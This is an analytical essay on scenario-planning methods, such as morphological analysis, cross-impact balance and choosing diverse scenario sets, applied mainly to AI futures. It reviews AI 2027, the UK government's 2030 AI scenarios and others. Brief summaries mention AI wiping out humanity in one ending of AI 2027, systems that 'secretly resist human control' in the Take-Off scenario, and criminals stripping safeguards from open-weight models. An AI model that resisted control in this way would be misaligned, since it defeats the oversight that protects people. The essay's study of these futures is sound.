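*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month story with two endings about a fictional American company that automates its own AI research. The story splits when an American oversight committee has to decide whether to slow down. In the "race" ending, the company carries on and AI wipes out humanity. In the "slowdown" ending, people survive, but a small group gains lasting control over the world.

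Before the story splits, AI progresses rapidly and China is a close rival, and China does not pause in either ending. Comparing the endings therefore cannot show how a plan would do if progress were slow or if China agreed to stop. The American government can choose to slow down, so for it the endings compare two strategies in one future, but they are two scenarios for a small country's government, which does not control that choice.

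The comparison is uneven even for the American government. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that the team wrote the race ending first, without aiming for any particular result, and then added a more hopeful branch from roughly the same starting point. In a footnote to the story, the team admits that the second ending was harder to write because they were trying to reach a good outcome from a difficult situation. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, describes only the race ending as realistic and says the slowdown depends on "wildly optimistic miracles". If so, the endings differ partly because of good luck, and a reader who attributes the whole difference to slowing down will overestimate how well that policy works.

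The pair also leaves out an agreement between the rivals. The same team described one in July 2026 in *AI 2040: Plan A*. As Rodriguez and Cox summarise it, the United States and China make a verified deal to prevent runaway AI progress, and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arrives in 2040 after a decade of careful work. According to the plan as quoted in Axios' *First look* (2026), companies in several countries develop AI slowly and openly instead of racing in secret. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes the plan as a wish list, not another prediction, so it gives governments another option to examine but is not evidence that such a deal is likely.

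### Five scenarios on two axes

*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), arranges its scenarios on two axes. The first is speed, which is whether AI automates AI research and improves quickly or progress levels off. The second is concentration, which is whether one actor dominates advanced AI or several compete. CFG has five scenarios, rather than the four that two axes would normally give, and each has two endings. "Plateau" and "Big AI" involve gradual progress, while "Diplomacy", "Arms Race" and "Take-off" involve fast progress.

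Big AI is hard to place on the second axis. Five American companies dominate the market, so by CFG's definition there are several actors. But in one of the endings, they are rumoured to have quietly agreed to divide the market and keep newcomers out, which would affect customers in much the same way as a single dominant company.

Speed and concentration may also be related. If AI speeds up AI research, a company with a small lead could use its better systems to extend that lead. Suppose fast progress has a 50% chance, and so does having one dominant actor. If the two factors are unrelated, each of the four boxes has a 25% chance. But if one actor dominates in 80% of the fast futures and 20% of the gradual ones, the fast box with a dominant actor and the gradual box without one have a 40% chance each, and the other two have 10% each. A planner who divides time equally among the boxes would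 then spend half of it on the two unlikely ones, which have a combined chance of 20%. That may still be worthwhile if a plan would fail disastrously in one of them, but the planner should choose it deliberately.

The double endings are the most useful part of CFG's design, because they show how much can vary within one scenario. In Plateau, the leading company makes a last attempt at a breakthrough by training a model with five times more computing power than any public model. In the first ending, "A bright winter", the result is disappointing and investment falls, but people keep using cheap and useful AI, helped by open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In the second ending, "Decentralised mayhem", the attempt succeeds. A rival soon releases an open-weight model that is nearly as good, outsiders remove its safeguards, and criminals use it to attack companies and local governments.

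A government that encouraged open-weight models would be glad of it in the first ending and would probably regret it in the second. The ranking of its options changes within a single scenario, so Plateau fails the test for this decision.

The Big AI scenario has the same problem for a European government deciding whether to pay for a domestic AI industry. In one ending, a European company builds a competitive model, and Europe copes when an American firm withdraws. In the other, Europe has no good substitute, and American firms can pressure its regulators by threatening to leave. The investment looks valuable if it produces a competitive company and much less so if it doesn't, but CFG's two axes don't indicate which will happen.

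To build the scenarios, CFG started with nine yes-or-no factors instead of crossing speed with concentration, because its team wanted to handle more dimensions than a two-axis grid allows. The factors include whether powerful open-weight models are publicly available and whether safeguards against misuse work, both of which help to separate the two endings of Plateau.

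## Combining many factors and removing contradictions

CFG's nine yes-or-no factors can combine in 2⁹, or 512, ways, far too many to write up as stories. Planners can reduce the number through morphological analysis, in which they list the values of several factors, form every combination and discard the contradictory ones without studying them further. CFG used this method alongside expert judgement and did not claim that others could replicate the result.

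The Swiss-American astronomer Fritz Zwicky (1898–1974) proposed the general version of the method and used it on problems from astronomy to technological forecasting. The planner states the problem, chooses the factors and gives each one a set of distinct values. A combination consists of one value from each factor, and Zwicky called the grid of all combinations a morphological box. The planner then removes combinations whose values contradict each other and looks for useful ones among the rest, each of which outlines a possible future.

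The values of a factor should not overlap, and together they should cover every case. In *N-Factorial Scenarios*, Roth, Kiškienė and colleagues (2024) criticise a published four-box grid about digital technology for breaking this rule. One of its axes ran from laissez-faire government to a government that actively builds new economic systems, which left no place for a centrally planned economy. They propose turning each end of an axis into its own yes-or-no question, so that two axes become four questions, with 16 combinations instead of four. Some of the 16 may be impossible, so planners need a way to find and remove them.

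### Checking pairs of values

Reading every combination soon becomes impractical, so analysts check pairs of values instead, which is called cross-consistency assessment. Ritchey (2015), in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, demonstrates it with a grid for judging how well Swedish rescue services are prepared for accidents with hazardous materials. The grid has five factors, including planning, training and equipment. Four of them have four values each and one has three, which gives 768 combinations.

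Five factors can be paired in ten ways. Six of these pairings involve only four-value factors and need 4 × 4 = 16 judgements each. The other four include the three-value factor and need 4 × 3 = 12 each. The total is

(6 × 16) + (4 × 12) = 96 + 48 = 144 judgements.

Each judgement is about whether two values can exist together. For example, Ritchey judges that a rescue service cannot have a full preparedness plan if its staff have only basic training. This removes every combination containing both values, which is 4 × 3 × 4 = 48 of the 768, because the other three factors can take any value. A combination remains only if none of its ten pairs is forbidden.

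The time saved increases with the size of the grid. A grid of ten factors with five values each would take eighteen and a half years to read at a minute per future. It has 45 pairs of factors, so checking them pair by pair takes 45 × 25 = 1,125 judgements, or less than 19 hours at a minute each.

### Impossible or merely unlikely

Values of two factors can be incompatible for different reasons. In a study of Swedish bomb shelters in the 1990s, the factors included where to build them and the aim of the policy. Building "only in the largest cities" logically contradicts giving everyone in the country the same quality of shelter, so no discovery could make the two compatible.

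Other pairs conflict only because of how the world works at present. In a Japanese study of natural disasters, Ritchey's grid ruled out preventing earthquakes, which he said was not possible "yet". People could bring about some other pairs but think they shouldn't. Swedish fire chiefs said that every rescue service could have specialised equipment, but that supplying it without proper training was bad policy.

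A ban of this last kind is reasonable in a grid of strategies, since the planner is choosing what to do. It would be a serious mistake in a grid of futures, because a planner who removes a future on the grounds that nobody should let it happen may remove the one that most needs preparation.

Zwicky worked by hand and marked each pair as possible or impossible. Computer support in the 1990s made finer distinctions practical, and Ritchey uses a third mark for pairs that are unlikely or far-fetched but not impossible. Analysts can also flag a pair as a "wild card" if new technology might make it possible. They should write down the reason for each judgement when they make it, because they will soon forget it and will need to explain it to others.

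Beginners often forbid too many combinations by treating an indirect link as a direct one. Suppose that, in a grid, a shortage of computer chips rules out fast AI progress, and slow AI progress rules out large job losses. If progress can also be moderate, and moderate progress is compatible with both a chip shortage and large job losses, then the two can occur together. Forbidding that pair would wrongly remove a possible future.

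Most grids keep between 1% and 10% of their combinations, according to Ritchey. Grids about the distant future often keep far more, because it is hard to be confident that something will remain impossible for decades. If a long-range study keeps very few, it is worth checking which judgements removed the rest.

### Threats to Norway

Johansen, in *Scenario modelling with morphological analysis*, describes a defence study that kept fewer than 2%. Norway's Chief of Defence wanted a set of scenarios covering every external threat to the country's security. Johansen's group used four factors:

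| Factor | Number of values | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | 4 | A state, a business, an individual |
| Goal | 4 | Regime change, political concessions, economic gain |
| Method | 8 | Control of territory, attacks on infrastructure, crime |
| Means | 6 | Large-scale military force, economic sanctions |

This also happens to give 768 combinations, but it takes 176 pairwise judgements instead of 144. Twelve combinations remained, and the group sorted them into six classes of scenario: strategic attack, limited attack, coercive diplomacy, terrorist attack, crime, and peacetime military operations. The terrorist class, for instance, covers three combinations in which networks or individuals attack infrastructure or the population to win political concessions. The classes help planners decide what the armed forces must be able to do. Planners then write more detailed cases within each class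 to decide how many ships or soldiers that takes.

The list omits the most severe threat. The group ruled out combining a state with military control over the whole of Norway. It thought only Russia might want such control, and judged that Russia would lack the capacity for the foreseeable future, given the long build-up required and the defence that Norway and NATO could prepare. The group also assumed that regime change required full control of the territory, which ruled out regime change too. In all, 264 of the 768 combinations contain full control, regime change or both, and none of them remained on the list.

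The judgement about Russia may well have been right, but it is a forecast of one country's strength, and the group marked it in its table with the same cross as a logical impossibility. The assumption about regime change is weaker, because foreign powers have helped to overthrow governments without occupying the country, as Britain and the United States did in Iran in 1953. Johansen recommends changing individual judgements to see how the results change, and these two would be good ones to change first.

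### The British government's AI scenarios

In 2023, the Government Office for Science used morphological analysis to build scenarios for AI in 2030, which government departments have since used to test policies. Its *AI 2030 Scenarios Report HTML (Annex C)* (2025) explains the method. The team consulted more than 70 experts, listed 27 uncertainties and grouped them into five factors: how capable AI is, how open access to it is, how safe it is, how much people use it, and how well countries cooperate. The team gave each factor two extreme outcomes, which it admitted was an "unrealistically binary simplification". This produced 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Consistency checks cut these to 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and interesting.

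A forbidden pair fixes two of the five factors and leaves the other three free, so the first ban removes 2³ = 8 combinations, a quarter of the grid. Later bans usually remove fewer, because earlier bans have already removed some of the same combinations. The team's account of its method does not list the pairs it rejected, but the four invented bans below would also leave 13 combinations.

| Invented ban | Combinations newly removed | Combinations left |
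|---|---|---|
| Low capability with high use | 8 | 24 |
| High use with poor safety | 4 | 20 |
| Poor safety with high global cooperation | 4 | 16 |
| High global cooperation with open access | 3 | 13 |

None of these pairs is a logical contradiction. The second, for example, is possible because people often rely on unsafe products.

After choosing the five scenarios, the team brought back some of the detail and scored each factor from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

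| 2023 scenario | Use | Safety | Global cooperation | Capability | Open access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 3 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| AI "Wild West" | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| AI Disappoints | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The only scenario with high use also has fairly good safety, so a planner could not use this set to test a strategy against widespread use of unsafe AI. No scenario scores above 3 for global cooperation, although half of the original 32 combinations had high cooperation. This was partly deliberate. GO-Science left out largely favourable futures because it wanted to test policies under difficult conditions, and most of its experts thought a good outcome would require government action. It also left out new action by the British government, which sensibly separates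 the planner's own choices from outside uncertainties. But Britain does not control whether the United States and China cooperate, so that rule does not justify leaving out a cooperative world.

Checking pairs saved no work in such a small grid, because five two-ended factors need 40 pairwise judgements but produce only 32 combinations. Grouping the 27 uncertainties saved more, since they would have produced 2²⁷, or about 134 million, combinations if each had two values. However, everything inside a group then had to change together. At the "less safe" end, for example, AI is hard to interpret, poorly aligned with society's values and already in use in critical systems. The two-ended grid therefore could not represent a future in which engineers understand AI poorly but keep it out of critical systems such as power stations.

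GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), published in June 2026, corrects one of these groupings. It separates job losses from the use of AI, because AI can spread widely without replacing many workers. That makes six factors, each scored from 1 to 5, and a grid of 5⁶ = 15,625 points. The scores are relative to what is plausible by 2030, so even a 1 for use means that people use AI widely. There are still five scenarios:

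- **Slow Burn:** AI progress slows and causes less disruption than people expected.
- **Open Frontier:** Progress slows, but openly available models are nearly as good as the best private ones, and criminals make wide use of them.
- **Augmented Growth:** AI can do most of what a remote worker does, but people stay involved and many new jobs appear.
- **Transformation Economy:** AI has similar abilities but replaces large numbers of workers, and most of the profits go abroad.
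- **Take-Off:** AI outperforms experts at almost every mental task, and some systems secretly resist human control.

The new set covers some of the gaps in the old one. In Augmented Growth, AI is widely used, job losses are limited, and countries agree on safety standards. In Take-Off, an arms race leads people to adopt AI quickly and neglect safety. The second invented ban would have excluded that future. Lifting that ban while keeping the other three restores only two combinations, for a total of 15, so keeping the doubtful pair would have added little work. One of the two has high capability, controlled access, poor safety, high use and little cooperation, which is very close to Take-Off.

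The 15,625 points measure how finely the team can describe a future, not how many futures it examined. GO-Science reports going from 32 to 13 to five for the original set but gives no such figures for the new grid. It developed the content of the new scenarios through research and expert input, then tested them in workshops and peer review.

The scenarios also generally assume that more capable AI will be more widely used, though the team acknowledges that laws, habits or restricted access could hold adoption back. Points with a 4 or 5 for capability and a 1 or 2 for adoption make up 2 × 2 × 5⁴ = 2,500 of the 15,625, or 16%. The director of the AI office should include at least one of these points when testing strategy A, which puts most of its money into retraining and adoption. In that future there would be fewer displaced workers to retrain, but the help with adoption might be worth more.

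### A survey covering 15 million combinations

Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, used a much larger grid to study the dangers of AI. It has 14 factors, such as how suddenly advanced AI arrives, which region develops it and how strong international governance is. Four factors have four values and ten have three, giving 4⁴ × 3¹⁰ = 15,116,544 combinations. They asked AI researchers, risk analysts and members of online forums to rate each value separately, and received 42 surveys about impact and 79 about likelihood. The study appeared in the journal *Futures* in August 2023.

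The team took values two at a time and averaged their likelihood ratings, rather than searching the 15 million combinations for contradictions. AGI had a rating of 0.51 and a competitive transition to advanced AI had 0.55, so the pair scored 0.53. A clustering algorithm then sorted 1,120 pairs into four groups with similar scores, which the team developed into four futures.

An average cannot reveal a contradiction, because two values rated 0.6 will score 0.6 together even if they exclude each other. The average is also not the probability that both will happen. If the ratings for AGI and a competitive transition were independent probabilities, the chance of both would be 0.51 × 0.55, or about 28%. But the ratings cannot be probabilities in the ordinary sense, since those for the three possible timelines add up to 1.51. The team did remove some inconsistent pairs, but the example it gives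 is a value paired with itself. Pairs with similar scores may have nothing else in common, so the futures are only as coherent as the team made them when writing them.

The four futures range from "Balancing Act", in which countries turn inward and advanced AI is more than 40 years away, to "Emergence", in which AI improves very suddenly during an arms race. The team rated Emergence as the least likely and the most harmful. Respondents in 2022 thought advanced AI was most likely to arrive in 20 to 40 years, which already looks late compared with forecasts from early 2026. The list of factors is less dated, though some respondents complained that the factors overlapped.

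### Combinations that sustain themselves

A combination can be free of contradictions and still be unlikely to last. Cross-impact balance, a method that Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle of the University of Stuttgart developed in 2001, looks for combinations that sustain themselves. Experts score how strongly each value of one factor promotes or hinders each value of another, usually from −3 to +3. They score each direction separately, because rain affects umbrella sales but umbrella sales don't affect rain. For each factor, the analyst adds up the scores that its possible values receive from the rest of the combination. The combination is consistent if the value it includes for each factor has the highest total or ties for it.

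*Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) gives an example in which five people may each agree with a statement, disagree or have no opinion, which makes 3⁵ = 243 combinations. One of the five, Tom, thinks highly of Helen and is less influenced by Max. The table shows how Tom is influenced if Helen agrees and Max disagrees.

| Influence on Tom | Agree | No opinion | Disagree |
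|---|---|---|---|
| Helen agrees | +3 | 0 | −3 |
| Max disagrees | −2 | 0 | +2 |
| Total | +1 | 0 | −1 |

Any combination in which Helen agrees, Max disagrees and Tom has no opinion fails, because Tom would be drawn towards agreeing. Changing Tom's opinion may then change Max's, since Max listens to Tom. In Weimer-Jehle's example, reaching a combination in which nobody has a reason to change their opinion takes five rounds of such changes.

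Only two of the 243 combinations are stable. In the first, nobody has an opinion. In the second, Nancy and Max agree and the other three disagree. Tom and Ray share a view in both, although neither influences the other directly. A check for logical contradictions would have kept all 243, since any two people can hold any two opinions without contradiction.

A planner should not always look for stability. An invented example about AI companies has three factors: rivalry is intense or mild, safety testing is hurried or thorough, and accidents are frequent or rare. Intense rivalry adds 2 to hurried testing, mild rivalry adds 2 to thorough testing, and frequent accidents add 3 to thorough testing. Hurried testing makes accidents frequent, and thorough testing makes them rare. Nothing in the example affects rivalry.

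Only one of the eight combinations, mild rivalry with thorough testing and rare accidents, sustains itself. If rivalry is intense, accidents push companies to test thoroughly until accidents become rare, and then the companies hurry again. A government may well need to prepare for that cycle, but a planner who kept only stable combinations would discard it. Analysts can find such cycles with Weimer-Jehle's procedure of repeated changes and report them along with the stable combinations.

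Listing every stable combination is practical only for fairly small grids. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) describes a version that instead runs many random simulations of the period from 2025 to 2050. Each run produces a sequence of linked scenarios, so the planner can see how one situation might turn into another.

### What the checks miss

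Three values can be impossible together even if every two of them are compatible. Imagine that American companies, Chinese companies and the rest of the world might each use either 20% or 40% of the world's AI chips. Any two of them could use 40% each, for a total of 80%, but all three would need 120%. The grid has eight combinations and needs 12 pairwise judgements. All 12 pairs pass, so checking pairs doesn't rule out the impossible combination.

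Planners can find such errors by reading each surviving combination as a whole. This is easy with 13, and writing a scenario's story is a good test of whether its parts fit together. With millions, somebody must first realise that a rule is needed, in this case that the shares cannot exceed 100%, and then have a computer apply it.

Experts may also rule out something that later becomes possible. Kilian and colleagues recall that in 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed releasing useful energy from atoms as "moonshine". Within 24 hours, Leo Szilard worked out the key idea behind the nuclear chain reaction. A panel of leading physicists that year might reasonably have crossed out every combination that included atomic power or atomic weapons.

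Planners can reduce this risk by permanently deleting only logical contradictions. They can put combinations that seem impossible for practical reasons on a second list, with the date and the reason. This list will sometimes be long, but they can test the strategy against only the most harmful combinations on it. For example, a planner can check whether Norway's defence plan would survive an invasion without thinking an invasion likely.

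A grid also contains only the factors that somebody thought of. Johansen says that his scenario classes cover every external threat to Norway, but concedes that he cannot be certain that no scenario lies outside the grid. One of his six means is "other means", which makes the list formally complete but does not tell a planner what to prepare for. GO-Science likewise notes that its six factors do not focus on social effects such as loneliness, and that public trust could be one of the main influences on how widely people use AI. Adding trust as a seventh factor with five values would take 150 more pairwise judgements and increase the grid to 78,125 points. That is manageable, but checking the original six factors would not have revealed that trust was missing.

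## Choosing a small set of scenarios from a large space

Removing contradictions often leaves far too many futures to write up. In a grid of ten factors with five values each, keeping only 1% of the combinations would still leave almost 98,000. Seeve and Vilkkumaa (2022) note in *Identifying and visualizing a diverse set of plausible scenarios for strategic planning* that people usually find it hard to compare many different scenarios, and planners who use such grids typically write up three to five. They can choose these by likelihood, severity, how much they differ from one another, or whether they would make the current plan fail.

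Choosing the most likely futures as scenarios tends to produce variations on a single future. Suppose a planner has ten yes-or-no factors, and each has an 80% chance of turning out as expected, independently of the others. The most likely future has no surprises and a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The next most likely futures have one surprise each and a probability of about 2.7% each. The five most likely futures are the expected one and four that each differ from it in one factor, with a combined probability of only 21%. The chance of two or more surprises is 62%, but none of the five scenarios has more than one. Under deep uncertainty, the planner would also lack reliable probabilities for ranking the futures.

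Choosing scenarios by severity, though natural for an emergency service, can produce a set that gives little help in choosing between plans. The worst futures may be several versions of the same catastrophe, and some may be so bad that every plan fails. Considering only severe futures also obscures the cost of precaution. If the director of the AI office looked only at catastrophes, strategy B's spending on safety testing would always seem worthwhile, and the director would never see a future in which displaced workers needed the money more.

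The most useful futures for repairing the current plan are those in which it fails, and analysts with a computer model can search for them. But the set of scenarios has to change whenever the plan does, and using it to compare plans is unfair. Scenarios chosen because plan A fails in them will make A look worse than plans B and C, whose failures nobody looked for.

### Measuring diversity

A simple way to measure how different two scenarios are is to count the factors on which they differ. A set is then as diverse as its most similar pair. The director could take three of the office's outside uncertainties, give each two values, and choose these four of the eight combinations:

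| Scenario | AI progress | Companies' safeguards | Other governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Slow | Work | Cooperate |
| 2 | Slow | Fail | Refuse |
| 3 | Fast | Work | Refuse |
| 4 | Fast | Fail | Cooperate |

Every pair of the four scenarios differs on exactly two factors, and no other set of four has a larger minimum difference between pairs. A factor distinguishes the most pairs when it splits the scenarios two against two, so that four of the six pairs differ on it. Three factors therefore produce at most 12 differences among six pairs, an average of two per pair, and the smallest difference cannot be larger than the average.

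The average alone is a poor guide because it can hide duplicates. A set containing scenario 1 twice and its exact opposite twice would also have an average difference of two, but it would describe only two futures.

The four scenarios include every combination of outcomes for any two factors. If a strategy fails whenever progress is fast and safeguards fail, for example, testing it in scenario 4 will reveal the failure. But no scenario combines fast progress, failed safeguards and other governments' refusal to cooperate, so these tests could miss a strategy that fails only when all three happen.

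That future belongs to the other four combinations, which form an equally diverse set. The office's strategies give a reason to choose some futures over others. A spends little on safety, so it would probably do worst in the future with all three problems. B would probably waste the most money in scenario 1, where nothing goes wrong. These two futures differ on all three factors, so any third combination differs from one of them on only one factor. The director therefore cannot include both and keep every pair of scenarios at least two factors apart. Including both is worth the loss of diversity, because diversity is only a rough substitute for knowing which futures matter to the decision.

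In *Choosing small sets of policy-relevant scenarios by combining vulnerability and diversity approaches* (2016), Carlsen, Lempert and colleagues were the first to combine the vulnerability and diversity criteria. From a large number of computer-generated futures, their method selects a few that differ from one another and expose weaknesses in the proposed policies. They applied it to plans for climate-resilient infrastructure in three African river basins, the Volta, the Orange and the Zambezi, and added the criteria one at a time to see how each affected the choice.

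Seeve and Vilkkumaa warn that when a factor has more than two values, maximising the differences between scenarios can leave some values out. Suppose slow, moderate and fast progress score 1, 2 and 3, and a planner picks the four scenarios with the largest total gap across their six pairs. Two slow and two fast scenarios have a total gap of 8, while one slow, one moderate and two fast have a total of 7. The planner would drop moderate progress, even though a strategy that is unimpressive in the other cases might do best there.

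Seeve and Vilkkumaa instead look for the smallest set that includes every value of every factor at least once. Among sets of that size, they prefer the one whose least consistent scenario is as consistent as possible. In their example of a Finnish electricity company, six factors give 1,728 possible combinations. Some factors have four values, so the set needs at least four scenarios. They also used the method to choose scenarios for Finland's National Emergency Supply Organization.

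This rule is too weak when every factor has only two values. Two opposite scenarios would then include every value of every factor, and the planner would be back to a binary framing. The rule works better as a minimum requirement, with the planner using diversity to choose among the sets that meet it.

*Systematic exploration of scenario spaces* (Carlsen, Eriksson and Dreborg) found that the storylines behind the emissions scenarios of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change were less diverse than they could have been. *Diversity in global environmental scenario sets* (Carlsen, Talebian and colleagues, 2024) examined six major sets and found that they did relatively well on diversity, but that planners face a trade-off between covering more possibilities and avoiding redundant scenarios. The office in the example faces this trade-off because any combination the director added as a fifth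 scenario would differ from three of the first four on only one factor.

### Twelve terrorism scenarios out of fifteen

American emergency planners derived a national list of response capabilities from 15 National Planning Scenarios. Twelve of the scenarios concerned terrorism, and according to Mengesha and colleagues, this emphasis skewed the list away from other threats.

The planners could have ranked response capabilities by the number of scenarios that called for each. A capability useful only against terrorists could then have scored as high as 12, but one useful only in the other emergencies could have scored at most 3, however many lives it would save.

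Counting the differences between scenarios might not have revealed the problem. Twelve attacks with different weapons, targets and cities would look diverse unless the planners had included the cause of the emergency as a factor and noticed that it hardly varied.

Mengesha and colleagues try to avoid this by choosing their factors in advance and then collecting a scenario for every combination. They use three yes-or-no factors, such as whether anyone intended the harm, which gives eight scenarios for each class of AI threat. They consider severity only when several scenarios fit the same combination, and then prefer the more severe. They doubt that anyone can avoid bias entirely, and argue that planners should at least make it visible. The set of scenarios can still be badly unbalanced on a factor that nobody declared.

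Planners who inherit an unbalanced set can give its scenarios different weights. *A weighting framework to improve the use of emissions scenario ensembles* (2026) does this for climate scenarios that nobody designed as a set, basing the weights on their relevance, quality and diversity. For the American set, planners might divide the weight equally between the terrorism scenarios and the others. Each terrorism scenario would then count for 1/24 of the total and each of the others for 1/6. This split is a judgement, as is weighting every scenario equally, which gives terrorism 80% of the total.

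### Generating sequences of events

A combination of values describes an end state but not the events that lead to it. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) presents a program that generates sequences of events and keeps one for each distinct outcome.

The analyst tells the program who the actors are, what they want, which events could happen, what each event requires and what it changes. The analyst also sets the starting situation and a limit on the number of events. The program rejects a sequence of events if it contains a contradiction, if an actor does something for no reason, or if an event is unconnected to the rest of the story. It also rejects any sequence that doesn't affect the organisation's concerns or that ends in the outcome the organisation already expected. It then keeps one of the remaining sequences for each outcome.

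The team demonstrates this with a simplified version of Shell's position in 1972. The outcome depends on whether the oil producers' cartel holds together and whether war breaks out between Israel and Egypt. With a limit of three events per sequence, there are 14 possible sequences, including one in which nothing happens, and the program keeps two. In one, war breaks out, the United States resupplies Israel, and the cartel imposes an embargo. In the other, the cartel splits and the American economy grows. A war with a divided cartel does not appear because that sequence takes four events. The team based its list of events on the real embargo, so the first sequence's resemblance to what happened in 1973 is not evidence of foresight.

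For a more serious test, the team set the program's starting date to 1 January 2021 and asked which wars might break out among China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States. Six countries form 15 pairs, so there are 2¹⁵, or 32,768, possible combinations of wars. The program could build sequences of up to five events, using 65 kinds of event. The initial relations between the countries came partly from a week of news reports.

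The program produced eight narratives, in which five of the 15 pairs of countries went to war. Iran fought Israel, the United States and Ukraine, and Russia fought Ukraine and the United States. Three of these five pairs had fought in reality by 1 January 2026. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Iran and Israel exchanged strikes in 2024 and 2025, and the United States and Iran attacked each other in June 2025. None of the other ten pairs went to war.

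At the start, the news data and other records put three pairs in the hostile category and four in the tense category. Simply choosing those seven pairs would have included all three wars. The search through sequences of events narrowed the seven to five and still included all three, which is useful but less impressive than finding three wars among 15 pairs. Someone who picked five of the 15 at random would have included all three only about 2% of the time.

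The team also defined war broadly, counting any exchange of strikes on the other side's forces or territory, even one lasting two days. In the program's own data, a war required at least 280 uses of force by each side in a week. Some of the stories are also odd. In the Ukrainian one, Ukraine asks Iran for support before Russia attacks, although the program had started with Iran hostile to Ukraine.

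Hindsight is a bigger concern, because the team wrote the model in 2026, after all three wars had happened. Abdelwahed and colleagues call the test an illustration, not a standalone test, and they used 2020 data to decide how bad the news had to be for a pair to count as hostile. But they also chose the countries, their motives and the events. The choice of countries is the most suspicious, since it includes both sides of all three wars. An analyst in January 2021 might have chosen India and Pakistan, or North and South Korea. The limit of five events matters less, because a limit of four puts the same five pairs at war. The team could get much better evidence by freezing the model now and comparing its scenarios with what happens over the next five years.

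A second test, on shipping, shows more clearly what the program can miss. It covered the Suez Canal, the Panama Canal, the port of Baltimore and the Strait of Hormuz, also from January 2021. The Suez scenarios included container lines diverting their ships, as they did from December 2023 after attacks in the Red Sea. They did not include factories stopping as a result, as happened in January 2024, when Tesla, Volvo Cars, Suzuki and Michelin halted production at European plants because parts and materials were late. In the model, a factory stops only after a disruption, three late deliveries and two withdrawals from its stock, which is more than the limit of five events. Raising the limit to seven added no new outcomes for Suez.

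The program also got the cause of the diversion wrong. In its story, something blocks the canal and the authorities later clear it. Attacks on ships were among the events it could have used, but it keeps only the first sequence it finds for each outcome. The difference matters to a manufacturer deciding how many parts to store. The *Ever Given*, a container ship, blocked the canal for six days in March 2021, while the lines were still avoiding the Red Sea two years after they diverted. (The team does not count the *Ever Given* as a success, because it used that blockage to set the program's threshold for a closed route.)

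When a drought reduced traffic through the Panama Canal, the shipping company Maersk moved some cargo across Panama by train. In the program's scenario, the canal was blocked and the ships went around South America. The program could not have produced the rail option because the model had no railway.

### Experts played by a language model

Planners can also use AI to supply the expert judgements behind a set of scenarios. In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, a single language model plays five experts discussing Germany's energy transition up to 2050. Their specialities are policy, technology, infrastructure and markets, society, and international affairs. They are instructed to argue and not to agree too quickly, but also to settle on one answer to each question and explain it.

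The simulated panel chose 15 factors with three values each, which gives more than 14 million combinations. It then scored how each value of one factor affects each value of another. With 210 ordered pairs of factors (15 × 14) and nine scores per pair, this took 1,890 scores, which would take a human panel a long time. The panel also rated its confidence in each score, and the computer used these ratings to vary the scores at random while it simulated many possible paths to 2050. A second simulated panel, playing stakeholders, chose the path it preferred after weighing considerations such as public acceptance against the speed of construction. This is a reasonable way to choose a goal, but testing a strategy also requires paths that nobody would prefer.

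The developers kept full transcripts so that people could check how the panels reached each decision. The transcripts run to more than 250,000 words, or almost 17 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. The developers also tested the scenarios by adding random shocks to the scores and measuring how often each scenario remained consistent.

The shocks can show whether a scenario depends on precise scores, but not whether the scores are roughly right. If the language model's scores wrongly imply that high carbon prices always reduce public support for climate policy, all five of its experts may make the same error, and small random changes will not correct it. Using different AI models for different experts, which the developers suggest as an option, might help a little. Asking human specialists to score a random sample of the pairs, without seeing the AI's answers, would be a better check.

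### Checking whether the range is wide enough

A set of scenarios can be diverse and still leave out an important part of the range. The British government's five AI scenarios for 2030 are diverse by a simple count of differences, since every pair differs on at least five of the six factors in GO-Science's own scores. In Take-Off, the most extreme scenario, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029.

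GO-Science published the set in June 2026. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. The most extreme scenario in the British set defines such AI in nearly the same way, so the forecasters thought it about as likely as not to arrive at least a year earlier than in that scenario.

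Counting differences could not reveal this, because it compares the scenarios only with one another. The date was also not one of the factors, since GO-Science scored how capable AI would be by 2030, not when it would reach that level. But the date matters to policy. A safety law that took effect in January 2029 would be just in time in Take-Off and would pass that part of the test in all five scenarios, but it could be more than a year late if the forecasters are right.

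To catch this, planners can look up the most extreme forecasts that informed people defend for each factor and check whether the scenarios extend that far, even if they do not believe the forecasts. Someone who gave Lifland and colleagues' estimate only a one-in-five chance of being sound, and otherwise ruled out such an early date, would still put the chance of that date at 7–13%, which is high enough to justify including a scenario for it.

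There was some warning before June, since Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding, a less demanding milestone, was already mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project. But the forecasters' range was also too narrow. In November they used a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to estimate that AI was speeding up AI progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Planners should therefore extend their scenarios somewhat beyond the most extreme current forecast.

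At the slow end of the range, none of the five scenarios describes a complete halt, because even GO-Science's lowest capability score means AI substantially better than the systems of 2026. That looks less serious than the omission at the fast end, which GO-Science could easily correct. It could keep the story of Take-Off, move its date to 2027, and ask departments which of their policies would no longer be ready in time.

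## Testing a strategy by computer in thousands of futures

Planners with a computer model can test a strategy in thousands of futures before they choose any scenarios, and then write scenarios about the futures in which the strategy fails.

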